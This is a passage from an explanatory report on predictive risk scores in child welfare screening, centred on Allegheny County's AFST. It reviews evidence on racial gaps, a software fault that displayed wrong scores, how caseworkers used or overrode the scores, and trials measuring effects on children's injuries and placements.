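Rittenhouse and colleagues applied a version of the method to Allegheny County data from before the AFST was introduced. Screeners there were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a neglect referral involving a Black child than one involving only White children. The gap was 6.4 points among referrals with similar details and the same risk score, which the researchers calculated afterwards. Among children with the same potential for future maltreatment, it was between 8.8 and 10.5 points. The researchers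 could give only a range because the county does not appear to assign screeners at random. They used later foster care placement as a proxy for maltreatment, so any bias in placements also affects this estimate.

### Poverty or biased decisions?

Poverty and biased decisions can both produce a racial gap, and researchers disagree about how much each contributes. Drake, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue in *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting, Substantiation and Placement* that poverty and related risks contribute more. They compared the racial gap in reports with gaps in measures that child protection agencies do not produce, including child poverty, infant mortality and child homicide. They reasoned that if bias were driving the reports, the reporting gap would be unusually large. In national data from 2005 to 2019, it was smaller than the Black–White gaps in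 these other measures. Among reported children in recent years, Black children were also less likely than White children to have the report confirmed or to be placed in care.

According to *Understanding Black-White Disparities in Illinois Child Welfare* (2026), people in Illinois reported Black children at nearly twice the rate of White children in 2021 (98.5 versus 51.2 per 1,000). Adjusting for neighbourhood poverty and the share of single-parent families reduced a gap of 44.5 per 1,000 to 1.3, which was not statistically significant. Because the adjustment uses figures for whole neighbourhoods, it cannot show whether equally poor Black and White families in the same neighbourhood are equally likely to be reported.

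Critics dispute both the data and the reasoning. NCCPR (2023), an advocacy group that opposes child removals it considers needless, questions the reliability of the federal database that Drake and colleagues used. It also attacks several of the researchers, including Putnam-Hornstein, one of the AFST's developers. Those attacks are irrelevant to the numbers, but the data do have gaps, since they exclude Pennsylvania entirely and the foster care figures also exclude New York and North Carolina.

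A more basic objection is that poverty and racism are not separate explanations. Thomas, Waldfogel and Williams (2023), in *Inequities in child protective services contact between black and white children*, treat systemic racism as a central cause of the gap and poverty as one way it operates. Overhage, Beyer and Iruka (2026), in a letter to a journal, point to state laws that define neglect to include being unable to afford what a child needs. Under such a law, poverty could fully "explain" a report about a child whose family's only problem is a lack of money. Adjusting for income would then make the racial gap disappear without showing that the children were in danger.

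This partly explains why the national studies disagree about what happens after a report. Drake and colleagues adjust for the typical household income of the child's own racial group in the county, which in St Louis County was $43,801 for Black households and $77,989 for White ones. This adjustment removes differences that arise through poverty. Baron and colleagues deliberately keep those differences, because they count it as indirect discrimination if staff treat poor families more harshly than the danger to the children warrants. Income adjustment cannot fully explain the disagreement, since Drake and colleagues' unadjusted figures also show fewer placements per report for Black children. The two teams also cover different years and ask different questions. A comparison of placements per report cannot take account of how many children would have been safe at home.

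When Baron and colleagues adjusted their Michigan estimate for traits such as the child's age, the family's size and the type of allegation, the gap among investigators fell only from 1.7 to 1.6 points. This suggests that those traits are not the cause. They do not name family income among the traits, so harsher treatment of poor families could still be part of the explanation.

Evidence from hospitals is also mixed. Shapiro, Preer and Kistin (2024), in *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine*, argue that much of the inequity begins when doctors decide whom to test and report. They cite evidence that doctors are more likely to evaluate and report Black and Native American children, although race does not independently change the risk of abuse. *Physical abuse of young children reported by medical professionals* found that the odds of agencies confirming a medical professional's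 report were 14 percent higher for Black children than for White children, after adjustment for neighbourhood disadvantage and other factors. This difference does not rule out bias among doctors. One would expect investigators to confirm fewer reports about Black children if doctors were reporting them on weaker evidence, but the investigators may be biased too.

Together, the studies suggest that poverty and the conditions that go with it account for much of the gap in who gets reported, and the Michigan study is good evidence that staff then treat some equally endangered children differently by race. It is much less clear how many reports about poor families describe danger and how many describe hardship. Neglect accounts for 74.3 percent of the children who enter the child welfare system, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Poverty and Neglect Synthesis* (2025), which describes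 separating neglect from poverty as a goal research has not yet reached. *From Reports to Permanency* (Kim, Schneider and Kim, 2026) notes that researchers know less about how poverty affects agencies' decisions than about its link with maltreatment. A model trained on those decisions cannot distinguish danger from hardship, because a removal looks the same in the data whether the parents were dangerous or could not pay the rent.

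## How caseworkers use and override the scores

Allegheny County's main safeguard against a biased or mistaken score is that a person makes the decision. According to *AFST Disparities*, a paper on the tool's racial effects, supervisors have the final say even under the high-risk protocol and may override its default.

This safeguard can fail in two ways. Staff may follow a score even when other information suggests it is wrong, which psychologists call *automation bias*. They may also disregard a useful score because they have seen the tool make mistakes, which is called *algorithm aversion*. Both are hard to study because researchers seldom know which scores are wrong, but a software fault in Allegheny gave them a way to tell.

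### Two and a half years of wrong scores

When the county launched the AFST in August 2016, some of the database queries that supplied the model wrongly returned zero for some counts and yes-or-no facts, including parts of a family's child welfare history. The model scored the family as if those records did not exist. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Lingwei Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that screeners did not know about it.

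After the county found the fault, it reran the model on corrected data, which let researchers compare the score a worker saw with the score the worker should have seen. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova first made this comparison in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). In a longer version published in 2022, they used regression to account for the type of allegation, the month and the individual screener.

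The 2022 version covers 10,946 referrals from the tool's first 17 months, all calls on which staff had discretion. The displayed score was too low in 53 percent of these, too high in 24 percent and correct in 22 percent. Most errors were small, and only 10 percent of scores were off by more than five points. Some differences had a legitimate reason, such as a change in who counted as the alleged perpetrator between the call and the second run. But the effect on the high-risk rule was large, and only 891 of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried the "mandatory screen-in" label did.

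Screeners relied on more than the score they saw. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. They also screened in referrals that qualified for the mandatory label at about the same rate whether or not the label appeared. Later events suggest they had good reason to depart from the displayed score. Among investigated referrals in the 11 to 15 range, the agency opened a case for services in more than half of those with an underestimated score and in 15 percent of the others.

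The most likely explanation is that screeners could still open the county's records, which showed the correct history even when the query had returned zero. The AFST did not show them the reasons for its score, and the researchers are unsure whether doing so would have helped. Screeners might have spotted the fault in a list of the model's inputs, or they might have relied on the list and decided they didn't need to check the original records.

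None of this shows that anyone recognised a wrong score. Suppose a mother has six earlier referrals, but the query returns zero and the screen shows 12 instead of 18. A screener who thinks 12 looks too low will send an investigator, but so will one who reads the history and ignores the score. The size of the error was also partly predictable from other facts about the case, so the affected families may have differed from the rest in ways that screeners could see. The episode does show that staff did not follow the score indiscriminately.

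Staff did take the score into account. In the 2022 analysis, the share of referrals screened in rose from 65 to 77 percent among those with a correct removal score of 18 or more, and fell from 61 to 49 percent among the others. But supervisors let staff screen out about a third of the referrals labeled for mandatory screen-in.

Screeners corrected for scores that were too low more than for scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova compared referrals with the same displayed score and similar characteristics. Screeners were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low, but under 4 points less likely when it was too high. The researchers suggest that staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly. Staff also seem to have screened in the 41 referrals that wrongly carried the mandatory label more often than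 later outcomes justified, but that is too few referrals for a firm conclusion.

Human review therefore seems to protect children whose scores are too low better than families whose scores are too high. The fault mostly removed information, so it provides little evidence about how staff treat scores inflated by old or misleading records, such as a parent's single night in jail years ago.

### Workers who learned the job with the score

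Many of the screeners in these studies had learned to read the county's records before the AFST existed. De-Arteaga and her co-authors asked whether people hired later would correct errors equally well. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked at the hotline before and after the tool's launch, with 16 junior screeners, who started after the launch, and 49 temporary screeners.

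The junior screeners followed the scores slightly more closely than the senior ones. Each extra point on the displayed score went with a 1.1 percentage point higher chance of investigation when a junior screener took the call, and 0.8 percentage points when a senior one did. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, that adds up to about 21 percentage points for junior screeners and 15 for senior ones. Senior screeners investigated more referrals at almost every score, though supervisors may have given them harder cases in ways the data do not capture.

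Experience made no detectable difference to how well screeners compensated for the fault. This is reassuring, but the junior screeners had at most three years in the job and worked in an office where senior colleagues still handled 41 percent of referrals. The result may not hold once no one at the hotline has worked without a score.

### Did workers narrow the racial gap?

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened to Black and White children if the county had acted on the score alone. While the paper was being published, the county told them that its data and its rules for excluding cases were different from theirs. It sent them a new dataset in April 2022, and they reran the full analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The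 score-only estimates given earlier, 71 and 51 percent, come from the original data, and the corrected figures are below.

| Share of children screened in | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the AFST | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the AFST | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The racial gap in screen-in rates is 10.8 points wider under the score-only rule than under the workers' decisions. But the rule would also have screened in 58 percent of all children, far more than the workers did, and investigating more families can by itself widen the gap. The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* made a fairer comparison by keeping the number of investigations the same. The score alone would then have screened in 66 percent of referrals involving Black children and 51 percent of other referrals, a gap of 15 points.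 Workers using the score screened in 62 and 53 percent, a gap of 9 points. By this measure, the workers narrowed the gap by 6 points rather than 10.8.

Cheng and colleagues also withdrew their finding that the score alone predicted the AFST's own target outcomes better than the workers' decisions did, by 51.0 to 46.5 percent. With the new data, the workers' decisions did better, by 50.4 to 48.4 percent, and the researchers no longer think their analysis can show which is more accurate. They add that the comparison was not quite fair to the workers, who are not trying to predict removal two years ahead.

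Workers may have narrowed the racial gap without trying to. The 2022 analysis found no sign that they responded to the scores differently for Black children. The gap was smaller because they used other information. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by one of the researchers, describes a worker who checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse, and said that a prison term ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today". Criminal records are more common among Black families in the county's data, so discounting old ones would narrow the gap.

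Erin Dalton, the county's human services director, called the researchers' report a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how the county uses the tool, according to the news site TribLive. She is right that the score-only figures do not describe what happened to families, so they do not measure the AFST's effect on racial disparity. The before-and-after figures in the table come closer to measuring that effect, and they show almost no change.

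The hypothetical is still useful because it shows how much depends on the people using the tool, which matters to any agency thinking of copying it with fewer or busier staff. In a news investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center, advocates raised this worry about systems with little or no human intervention. The hypothetical was also partly real, because the county's mandatory screen-in rule attached a default decision to the score. In the corrected data, 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of White children fell under that rule.

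If it is the workers who keep the gap from widening, they have to do so on every shift. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls this ironic, since the tool was supposed to simplify screening decisions but has made them more complex.

### What workers know about the model

Before the launch, Allegheny staff had a three-hour training session on what predictive risk modelling is, how the developers had built the model and how well it predicted. This does not seem to have been enough, since *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making* (Trail, 2024) summarises the interviews by Cheng and colleagues as showing that screeners did not particularly understand how the AFST worked.

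Interviewed workers had views about when to rely on the score. They weighed it against what they knew from the call and their sense of what the model could and could not do. They also felt pressure from their organisation over how they used the score, and they knew that it predicted something other than what they had to decide.

A worker can reasonably discount a score on that last ground without knowing any statistics. To correct a score well for other reasons, a worker has to know roughly what is in it. For example, a screener who wrongly thinks the score leaves out a father's jail record may count the record twice.

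### Meetings on tape in Douglas County

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2026) used verbatim transcripts of screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, which are better evidence than interviews because interviews rely on what workers remember and choose to tell. As part of a trial, the county randomly assigned teams to see the score or not, and it agreed to film the meetings soon after it introduced the tool. The 41 usable recordings cover 207 referrals, some discussed with the score and some without. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral. Those with access to the score looked at it after forming an initial view and were then supposed to take it into account.

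When a score confirmed a team's view, the team said so and moved on. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. The Allegheny fault could not reveal this weakness in human review. When a team and a model make the same mistake, perhaps because both rely on the same past records, the agreement only makes the team more confident.

Workers treated the scale as a verdict for or against investigating, and scores in the middle, which supported neither, had little influence. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant, and another called such scores useless. The screen also showed what share of children with each score later entered care, which would have partly explained what a 12 meant. That share was below 5 percent for scores under 9 and reached 35 percent at a score of 20. The transcripts contain no discussion of these percentages.

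Extreme scores got more attention, but they seldom changed a decision. When a score surprised them, teams usually attributed it to something the model had missed or overweighted. They screened out one referral with a score of 19 because the concerns were in the past and the agency had already looked into them. Another referral with the same score alleged physical and supervisory neglect, but a caseworker argued that the child was not malnourished, had some soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school.

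Some of these explanations were sound, such as that the model did not use the current allegation, so its score could not reflect that a mother had just injured her child. Others were guesses, as when workers assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although the Douglas County model did not use criminal records. Some workers admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not know which data went into the score.

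The researchers found only two decisions that a high score changed. In the first, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one member pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reconsidered. In the second, a team was about to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. One caseworker was uncomfortable doing so after seeing a score of 20, so the team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a joint investigation. In both cases the score prompted people to look again at evidence they already had, which is close to what the tool's designers intended.

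There was no statistically significant link between scores and decisions across the referrals, but the sample was small enough that a moderate link could have gone undetected. The study did not check which decisions were right. The workers knew researchers were recording them. The tool was new at the time, and the county has since updated it and moved the meetings online, so staff may use it differently now.

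The results are similar to those from Allegheny in that staff in both counties responded to high scores rather than lower ones. Allegheny sets a default decision for high scores and requires a supervisor's approval to override it, and its staff changed their decisions more. The comparison cannot show that this rule caused the difference, especially since the fault kept the label off most of the referrals it should have covered.

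### An experiment with lawyers and judges

Courts decide whether to remove a child, so Trail, a former foster care attorney, tested whether scores could also influence lawyers. About 250 people with experience of child welfare or juvenile law completed an online survey. Most were practising lawyers, and only 10 were judges. They read two accounts of possible neglect based on real Texas cases, one about a 10-year-old boy and one about a 5-year-old. Acting as the judge, they rated from 1 to 6 how likely they were to take each child into state custody. They then saw a randomly assigned risk score of low, medium or high and answered again.

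Participants' first answers were the best predictor of their second answers, but the risk scores also affected them. Compared with a low score, a high score raised the rating for state custody by 0.61 points for the older boy and 0.79 for the younger. A medium score raised it by 0.29 points for the older boy and 0.37 for the younger. Participants' confidence in their answers hardly changed.

Trail concludes that even a moderate score pushes lawyers towards removal. Its comparison with people who saw a low score does not establish this, because the low score may have pushed them towards leaving the child at home while the moderate score had no effect. The survey also told participants that the model was 90 percent accurate, which is higher than can be claimed for any of these tools, and asked them to answer again "given" the new score, which invites a change. A shift of half a point on a rating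 scale does not show how many real orders would be different. Only 10 participants were judges, so the study is evidence about lawyers rather than judges.

It gives some support to Allegheny's policy of keeping the score out of court. The county designed the tool that way, and a Pittsburgh child welfare attorney told Trail that it discouraged courts and lawyers from asking about the score. Trail argues instead that once a score has helped to start a case, it is evidence like any other, and lawyers have a professional duty to ask for it and test it.

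Both positions have merit because they concern different questions. The score is calculated from old records before anyone visits the home, so it does little to help a judge decide whether a child is safe today, and it could mislead the judge. A parent who wants to know why the agency came to the door has a much stronger claim to see the score.

### Who answers for a shared decision

A supervisor in Allegheny is formally responsible for each screening decision. That is reasonable for the part a supervisor controls, which is judging whether the caller's account and the family's records justify an investigation. But county leaders and the developers chose removal as the target outcome, decided how much an old jail record should count, and set the threshold at 18. Those choices affect every referral, and if they are wrong, a supervisor cannot correct them by being careful.

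The faulty scores make the division of responsibility between staff and the county clearer. If a screener and supervisor dismissed a call about a child whose score read 9 and should have read 18, they could fairly be asked why they had not looked at the family's history. Only the county could explain why its software had displayed the wrong number for two and a half years. The county disclosed the fault and gave researchers the data to study it, which De-Arteaga and her co-authors praise as uncommon. Such disclosure is a large part of accountability, though it came too late for the families whose calls staff had already decided.

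Default rules also change who has to give reasons. A supervisor who overrides the high-risk protocol must explain the decision in writing, while one who accepts it need not. The county's files can therefore show why supervisors disagreed with the model, but they may contain no human reason for an investigation that went ahead by default. Overriding also exposes the supervisor to more risk, because the decision will be on record if a high-scoring child comes to harm after the call is screened out. In Douglas County, where the score carried no default, one team still worried that the score would lead a supervisor to reverse its decision to screen out a referral.

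Trail cites scholars who warn that people who work with machine advice can become unsure whether they or the machine made the decision. The practical answer is to hold each party responsible for what it could have done differently. The supervisor is responsible for the judgement in each case, and the county for the model, the default and the accuracy of what appears on the screen.

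## Measured effects on children and families

A model can rank families accurately without helping children, because workers may ignore its scores or act on them in ways that don't help. To measure a tool's effect, researchers have to compare families whose workers had a score with similar families whose workers did not. A randomised trial is the most reliable way to do this. Workers see scores only for randomly chosen families, so the two groups should not differ in any other systematic way.

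Two trials have reported later outcomes for children. Grimon and Mills ran theirs at the screening stage in the large Colorado county whose morning team meetings are described above. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo tested a score in Northampton County during investigations, when supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, 2026). Baron also led the Michigan research on unwarranted disparity.

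In a separate trial in Douglas County, which produced the transcripts of caseworkers' meetings, researchers assigned the score to teams by day, so a family reported again could move from one group to the other. According to Grimon and Mills, the researchers found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. But the pandemic and the assignment method left too little statistical power to detect effects on children.

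Three more studies are *quasi-experiments*, in which researchers rely on a change they did not control, such as a tool's launch date, instead of random assignment.

| Study | Place and stage | Cases | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Colorado county, screening | 4,681 children | Score shown or hidden at random |
| Baron and colleagues | Northampton County, investigation | 4,752 child referrals | Randomised access to the score |
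| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Allegheny County, screening | 79,725 neglect referrals | Before and after the AFST |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Western US county, screening | 6,845 records in the main analysis | Morning and afternoon teams |
| Eiermann | 121 counties, investigation | 1,028,074 investigations | Year before and year after adoption |

People close to the tools did much of this research. The AFST's developers, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, co-wrote the Allegheny study. Vaithianathan also co-wrote the study of morning and afternoon teams, and her group built the model used in the Colorado trial. Grimon and Mills are university economists who did not build the model, and a Princeton research centre funded their trial. But the trial is part of the two developers' research programme, and Vaithianathan's centre supplied the scores and the random assignments. Eiermann was further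 removed from the tools and could not obtain the scores, because the software is proprietary and the licences are restrictive.

### Injuries and hospital visits

The Colorado trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. When a household first came up, software randomly assigned whether the team could see its score, and the household kept that assignment if someone reported it again. Teams did not have to open the tool, but they recorded a score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see one. Grimon and Mills excluded 238 children because a coding error had overwritten some families' assignments. Among the remaining children, the groups looked similar at the start.

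The researchers then linked the children to statewide hospital and emergency room records up to June 2022. They excluded the first 30 days after each referral because an investigation can itself lead to a medical check.

Hospital admissions for injury were 21 percent lower among children whose teams could see the score, at about 132 per 1,000 children compared with 166. An earlier draft reported a 29 percent reduction. The p-value is 0.068, so if the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about seven times in 100. The published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent.

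| Hospital outcome | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | −13% | 0.112 |
| Admissions with an injury | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | −34% | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment confirmed by a doctor | −16% | 0.585 |
| All six combined | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |

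All six outcomes fell, but none of the individual changes is significant at the 5 percent level. The drop in the combined index, which gives the six equal weight, is just significant. It is small for the average child, about a ninth of the difference between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not. Much of the drop came from a few children with very frequent hospital visits. In the group without the score, 1.5 percent of children were among the worst-off 1 percent of the whole sample, compared with about 0.6 percent in the group with the score, or roughly 20 fewer children.

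With this many outcomes, it matters which ones the researchers chose in advance. Their original plan, posted in the American Economic Association's public register of trials (the AEA RCT Registry), included hospital claims for injuries and emergency visits, along with dozens of measures from the agency's own records. The researchers added the detailed hospital measures in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they had the records, so they could not have chosen those measures based on the results. They did not plan the combined index or the comparison of the worst-off 1 percent in advance. Other ways of combining the outcomes gave similar results. The weakest result was for a simple count of visits, which fell 13 percent with a p-value of 0.100.

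Grimon and Mills found no significant change in total or low-priority hospital visits. Both should have fallen if admissions dropped because frightened parents were keeping their children away from hospitals. For about 11 percent of the families assigned to have a visible score, the score was temporarily unavailable, and their children did no better than those in the group without scores. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the tool reduced serious harm, though the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

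### Which families the agency investigated

When teams in the trial had the score, they did not investigate more families overall or more high-scoring families. This makes the fall in injuries puzzling. If the score did not increase these investigations, it must have helped in some other way.

Grimon and Mills argue that teams got better at choosing among families with similar scores. Children screened out by teams that saw the score later had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower than children screened out by teams that did not. The agency investigated neither group, so the difference suggests that teams with the score were screening out safer children. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children screened in by teams with the score, compared with 6 percent of those screened in by teams without it. The investigators did not have the score, so it probably did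 not make them look harder for injuries.

Teams that have to piece together a family's history from old files may run out of time before comparing it with the current call. The score summarises that history, which may free them to ask what has changed. For example, two families could both score 17 even though one had several neglect reports years ago and the other has had three since the spring. The teams' notes give this idea some support. With the score available, teams mentioned siblings or custody more often, by 4.1 percentage points, and used timing words such as "new" or "prior" more often, by 4.3 points. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated referrals, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. However, word counts are weak evidence of how people reason, and the Douglas County transcripts contain only two decisions that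 a high score clearly changed.

In Allegheny County, where investigation is the default for high scores, the AFST led staff to investigate more of the highest-scoring referrals. Rittenhouse and colleagues measured two kinds of mistake before and after the launch. They counted a screened-out referral as a miss if a child on it entered foster care within six months, and a screened-in referral as unnecessary if no child on it did.

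| Share of all neglect referrals | Before the AFST | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, White children | 1.50% | 1.17% |
| Missed, Black children | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated without a removal, White children | 37.0% | 35.6% |
| Investigated without a removal, Black children | 42.8% | 41.2% |

Both kinds of mistake became rarer for both groups. Among abuse referrals, which the county must investigate whatever the score, the share without a removal rose, so a general trend in the county does not explain the improvement. But the drop in misses came from high-scoring referrals, and part of it occurred simply because the agency screened out fewer of them, leaving fewer in which a miss could happen. Investigations without a removal also became more common among high-scoring referrals. The researchers think these families may have benefited anyway, for example from services that made removal unnecessary,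 but they did not measure this.

An older evaluation of the AFST had similar results. The county hired Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who had not built the tool, to carry it out, and they published it in 2019. They compared trends before the tool's launch with trends in the 17 months after it. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the evaluation had limited statistical power but suggested that screening became more accurate, particularly for White children. Those 17 months fell within the period when faulty queries were producing wrong scores, so the evaluation tested a tool that was not working as intended.

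A technical limit in the county's computer system meant that morning teams could open the score but afternoon teams could not, which looks like a natural experiment. Haim and Vaithianathan report that access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk referrals but did not increase investigations of high-risk ones. They also report that the effects faded over time, even though teams were opening the tool more often.

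These results are weak evidence. In the abstract, the researchers describe a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the gap between two groups before a change with the gap afterwards, but in their discussion of limitations they concede that this was impossible because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning from afternoon sessions throughout the period. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48 percent of their referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was 11 for both. Without knowing the gap before the launch, nobody can tell how much of this difference came from the score and how much from the teams or the calls they received.

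The county has a formal investigation track and a less intrusive one. The researchers conclude that the score moved low-risk cases towards the less intrusive track, but their model with the most controls does not support this. In that model, use of the tool was associated with a 6-point rise in formal investigations and an 8-point fall in the less intrusive kind among referrals in the lowest risk category.

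### Confirmed findings, placements and later referrals

A score can influence more serious decisions once an investigation is under way. In Northampton County, supervisors saw the score alongside the usual case records. Baron and colleagues found that access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later referrals.

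Later referrals may have fallen because the added attention made children safer. Some of the fall could also come from the placements themselves, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a caller might report. Counts of placements and referrals cannot show whether the extra placements were good for the children, because that depends on how they would have fared at home with help.

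The Colorado trial found no detectable effect on placements or later referrals. The placement result means little, because only 2.2 percent of the children entered foster care during the trial. A trial of this size had only about a one in five chance of detecting a 15 percent change in placements caused by the score. Later referrals fell by an estimated 5 percent, which could easily be chance. Grimon and Mills suspect that referrals are a poor measure of harm because they depend so much on who is watching. Referrals from the police fell by 12.5 percent and those from schools and other education staff rose by 7.6 percent, though neither change was statistically significant.

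Eiermann studied whether investigators confirmed or rejected allegations in 121 counties across eight states. Nearly all the counties used Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback. He matched each investigation from the year after a county adopted its tool with similar ones from the same county in the year before. The confirmation rate fell by 0.8 percentage points, a relative decline of about 4 percent, but rose by 2.1 points among the tenth of children at highest risk.

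The increase could mean that investigators looked more closely at flagged cases and found maltreatment they would otherwise have missed, or that a high score made them more willing to believe an allegation. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Eiermann also estimated the risk groups from each child's age, sex and history of maltreatment findings, so they may not match the scores caseworkers saw.

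His evidence that confirmations rose among poor children is indirect. He found that children in the highest-risk tenth were 1.4 times as likely as the average investigated child to come from a family on public assistance, but he did not estimate the effect separately for poor families. The extra confirmations probably fell disproportionately on poor families, though the study does not show that the tools treated a poor family more harshly than a better-off one with the same history.

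Rapid Safety Feedback is meant to help agencies prevent repeated maltreatment, but the share of children with another confirmed finding within 12 months rose by 1.3 percentage points after agencies adopted it. Eiermann advises caution about attributing this rise to the tool, based on the results of repeating the analysis with a false date for the tool's adoption. None of his checks showed a reduction. He did not use counties without a tool as a comparison group because he judged that they differed in too many ways. He adjusted for time trends, local poverty and agency funding, but other policies introduced in the same year could still have affected the results.

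### Racial gaps

The best evidence on race comes from Allegheny, where far more referrals involve Black children than in the Colorado county. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the AFST narrowed the 10.9-point gap in screening rates between Black and White children by 3.3 points (95 percent confidence interval about 1.9 to 4.7). The rate fell by about 4 points for Black children and hardly changed for White children. Among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, the gap narrowed by 6.0 points, or about two-thirds.

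The overall gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then partly reopened, while the improvement among high-scoring referrals lasted. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues' corrected figures, given above, show almost no change in the gap. Cheng's team counted children instead of referrals and used a different dataset, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the difference between them is a reason not to treat 3.3 points as exact.

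The racial gap in removals within three months narrowed by 1.9 points in a simple before-and-after comparison. Some other effort by the county to treat families more equally could explain this change. A countywide effort should also affect abuse referrals, so the researchers used those as a comparison group. With that comparison, the estimated narrowing was 1.7 points, about half of the earlier gap. This estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and its confidence interval runs from a narrowing of about 3.5 points to no change.

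In the simplest version of the Allegheny estimate, the gap in removals between Black and White children narrowed because the share of neglect referrals followed by a removal fell by about 1.4 percentage points for Black children and rose by about 0.5 points for White children.

Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the narrowing of the gap to the high-risk protocol, because the gap narrowed most among the referrals it applies to. The software fault makes this less certain, because in the tool's first 17 months it kept the "mandatory screen-in" label off most of the referrals that should have carried it. The researchers say the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals, but figures from De-Arteaga and her co-authors contradict this. The researchers also say they avoided the fault by using recalculated scores. These scores let them sort referrals properly by risk but do not change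 what the screeners saw, so the study measures the effect of the AFST with the fault included.

The Colorado trial provides much less evidence about racial differences, because only 170 of its children, about 4 percent, were Black. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to screen in a low-scoring Black child than a low-scoring child who was not Black. With the score, the rates were similar, but some of the groups in this comparison contain as few as 23 children. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant reduction in the health gaps between disadvantaged children and others, which Grimon and Mills traced to a problem with a software command. The corrected estimates still show the gaps falling by 50 to 80 percent, but they are too imprecise to rule out no change.

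At the investigation stage, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the Northampton score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. Eiermann found that confirmed findings fell by 0.8 points for Black children and 1.2 for Hispanic children, while the 0.5-point fall for White children was not statistically significant. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.3 or 0.4 points, so chance could easily produce the differences between groups, and they don't establish that disparities narrowed.

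### Why the results differ

| Outcome | Screening | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Action on the highest-risk children | More investigations in Allegheny, no more in Colorado | More placements and services in Northampton, more confirmed findings across 121 counties |
| Later harm or reports | Fewer injury admissions in Colorado | Fewer referrals in Northampton, no drop in repeat findings across 121 counties |
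| Black–White gap in decisions | Narrower in Allegheny, uncertain in Colorado | No evidence of widening in Northampton, uncertain across 121 counties |

This is partly because workers' options depend on the stage of the case. A screening team can only decide whether to send an investigator. During an investigation, staff can order services or ask a court to remove a child, so a high score can lead much more directly to a placement.

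The rules for using a score also matter. Colorado teams could ignore the score, whereas Allegheny supervisors had to give a reason for screening out a high-scoring referral, and flags from Rapid Safety Feedback commonly led to a second review. The way a score is displayed may also have some influence. Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals just above and below the points where the colour on the screen changed. Referrals just above the change from orange to red, or from "high" to "very high", were investigated more often, although the county had attached no recommendation to either category. Most of the other colour changes made no difference.

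A default rule would not necessarily have helped in Colorado. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Compulsory investigation might therefore have protected children whose scores were hidden from teams, but it would have prevented little further harm where teams could see the scores.

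Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the score outperform the model alone. They compared the trial's results with a hypothetical rule of investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. This comparison favours the model because it assumes that no child whom workers investigated would have been worse off if the model had screened them out. Even so, the workers did slightly better on child harm, but the difference was not statistically significant. The case for keeping workers in charge is clearer on fairness, because the rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the score.

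The studies also measure success differently. Hospital injuries are largely independent of the agency, while confirmed findings depend on how thoroughly its staff investigate. Eiermann's results and the Colorado trial's do not contradict each other, because a tool that draws attention to the right families could both reduce injuries and increase confirmed findings.

### Effects that none of the studies measured

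None of the studies measured the harm an investigation itself can do to a family. In Colorado the number of investigations stayed the same but different families were investigated, so the total burden may not have changed much. In Allegheny families with high scores bore more of the burden.

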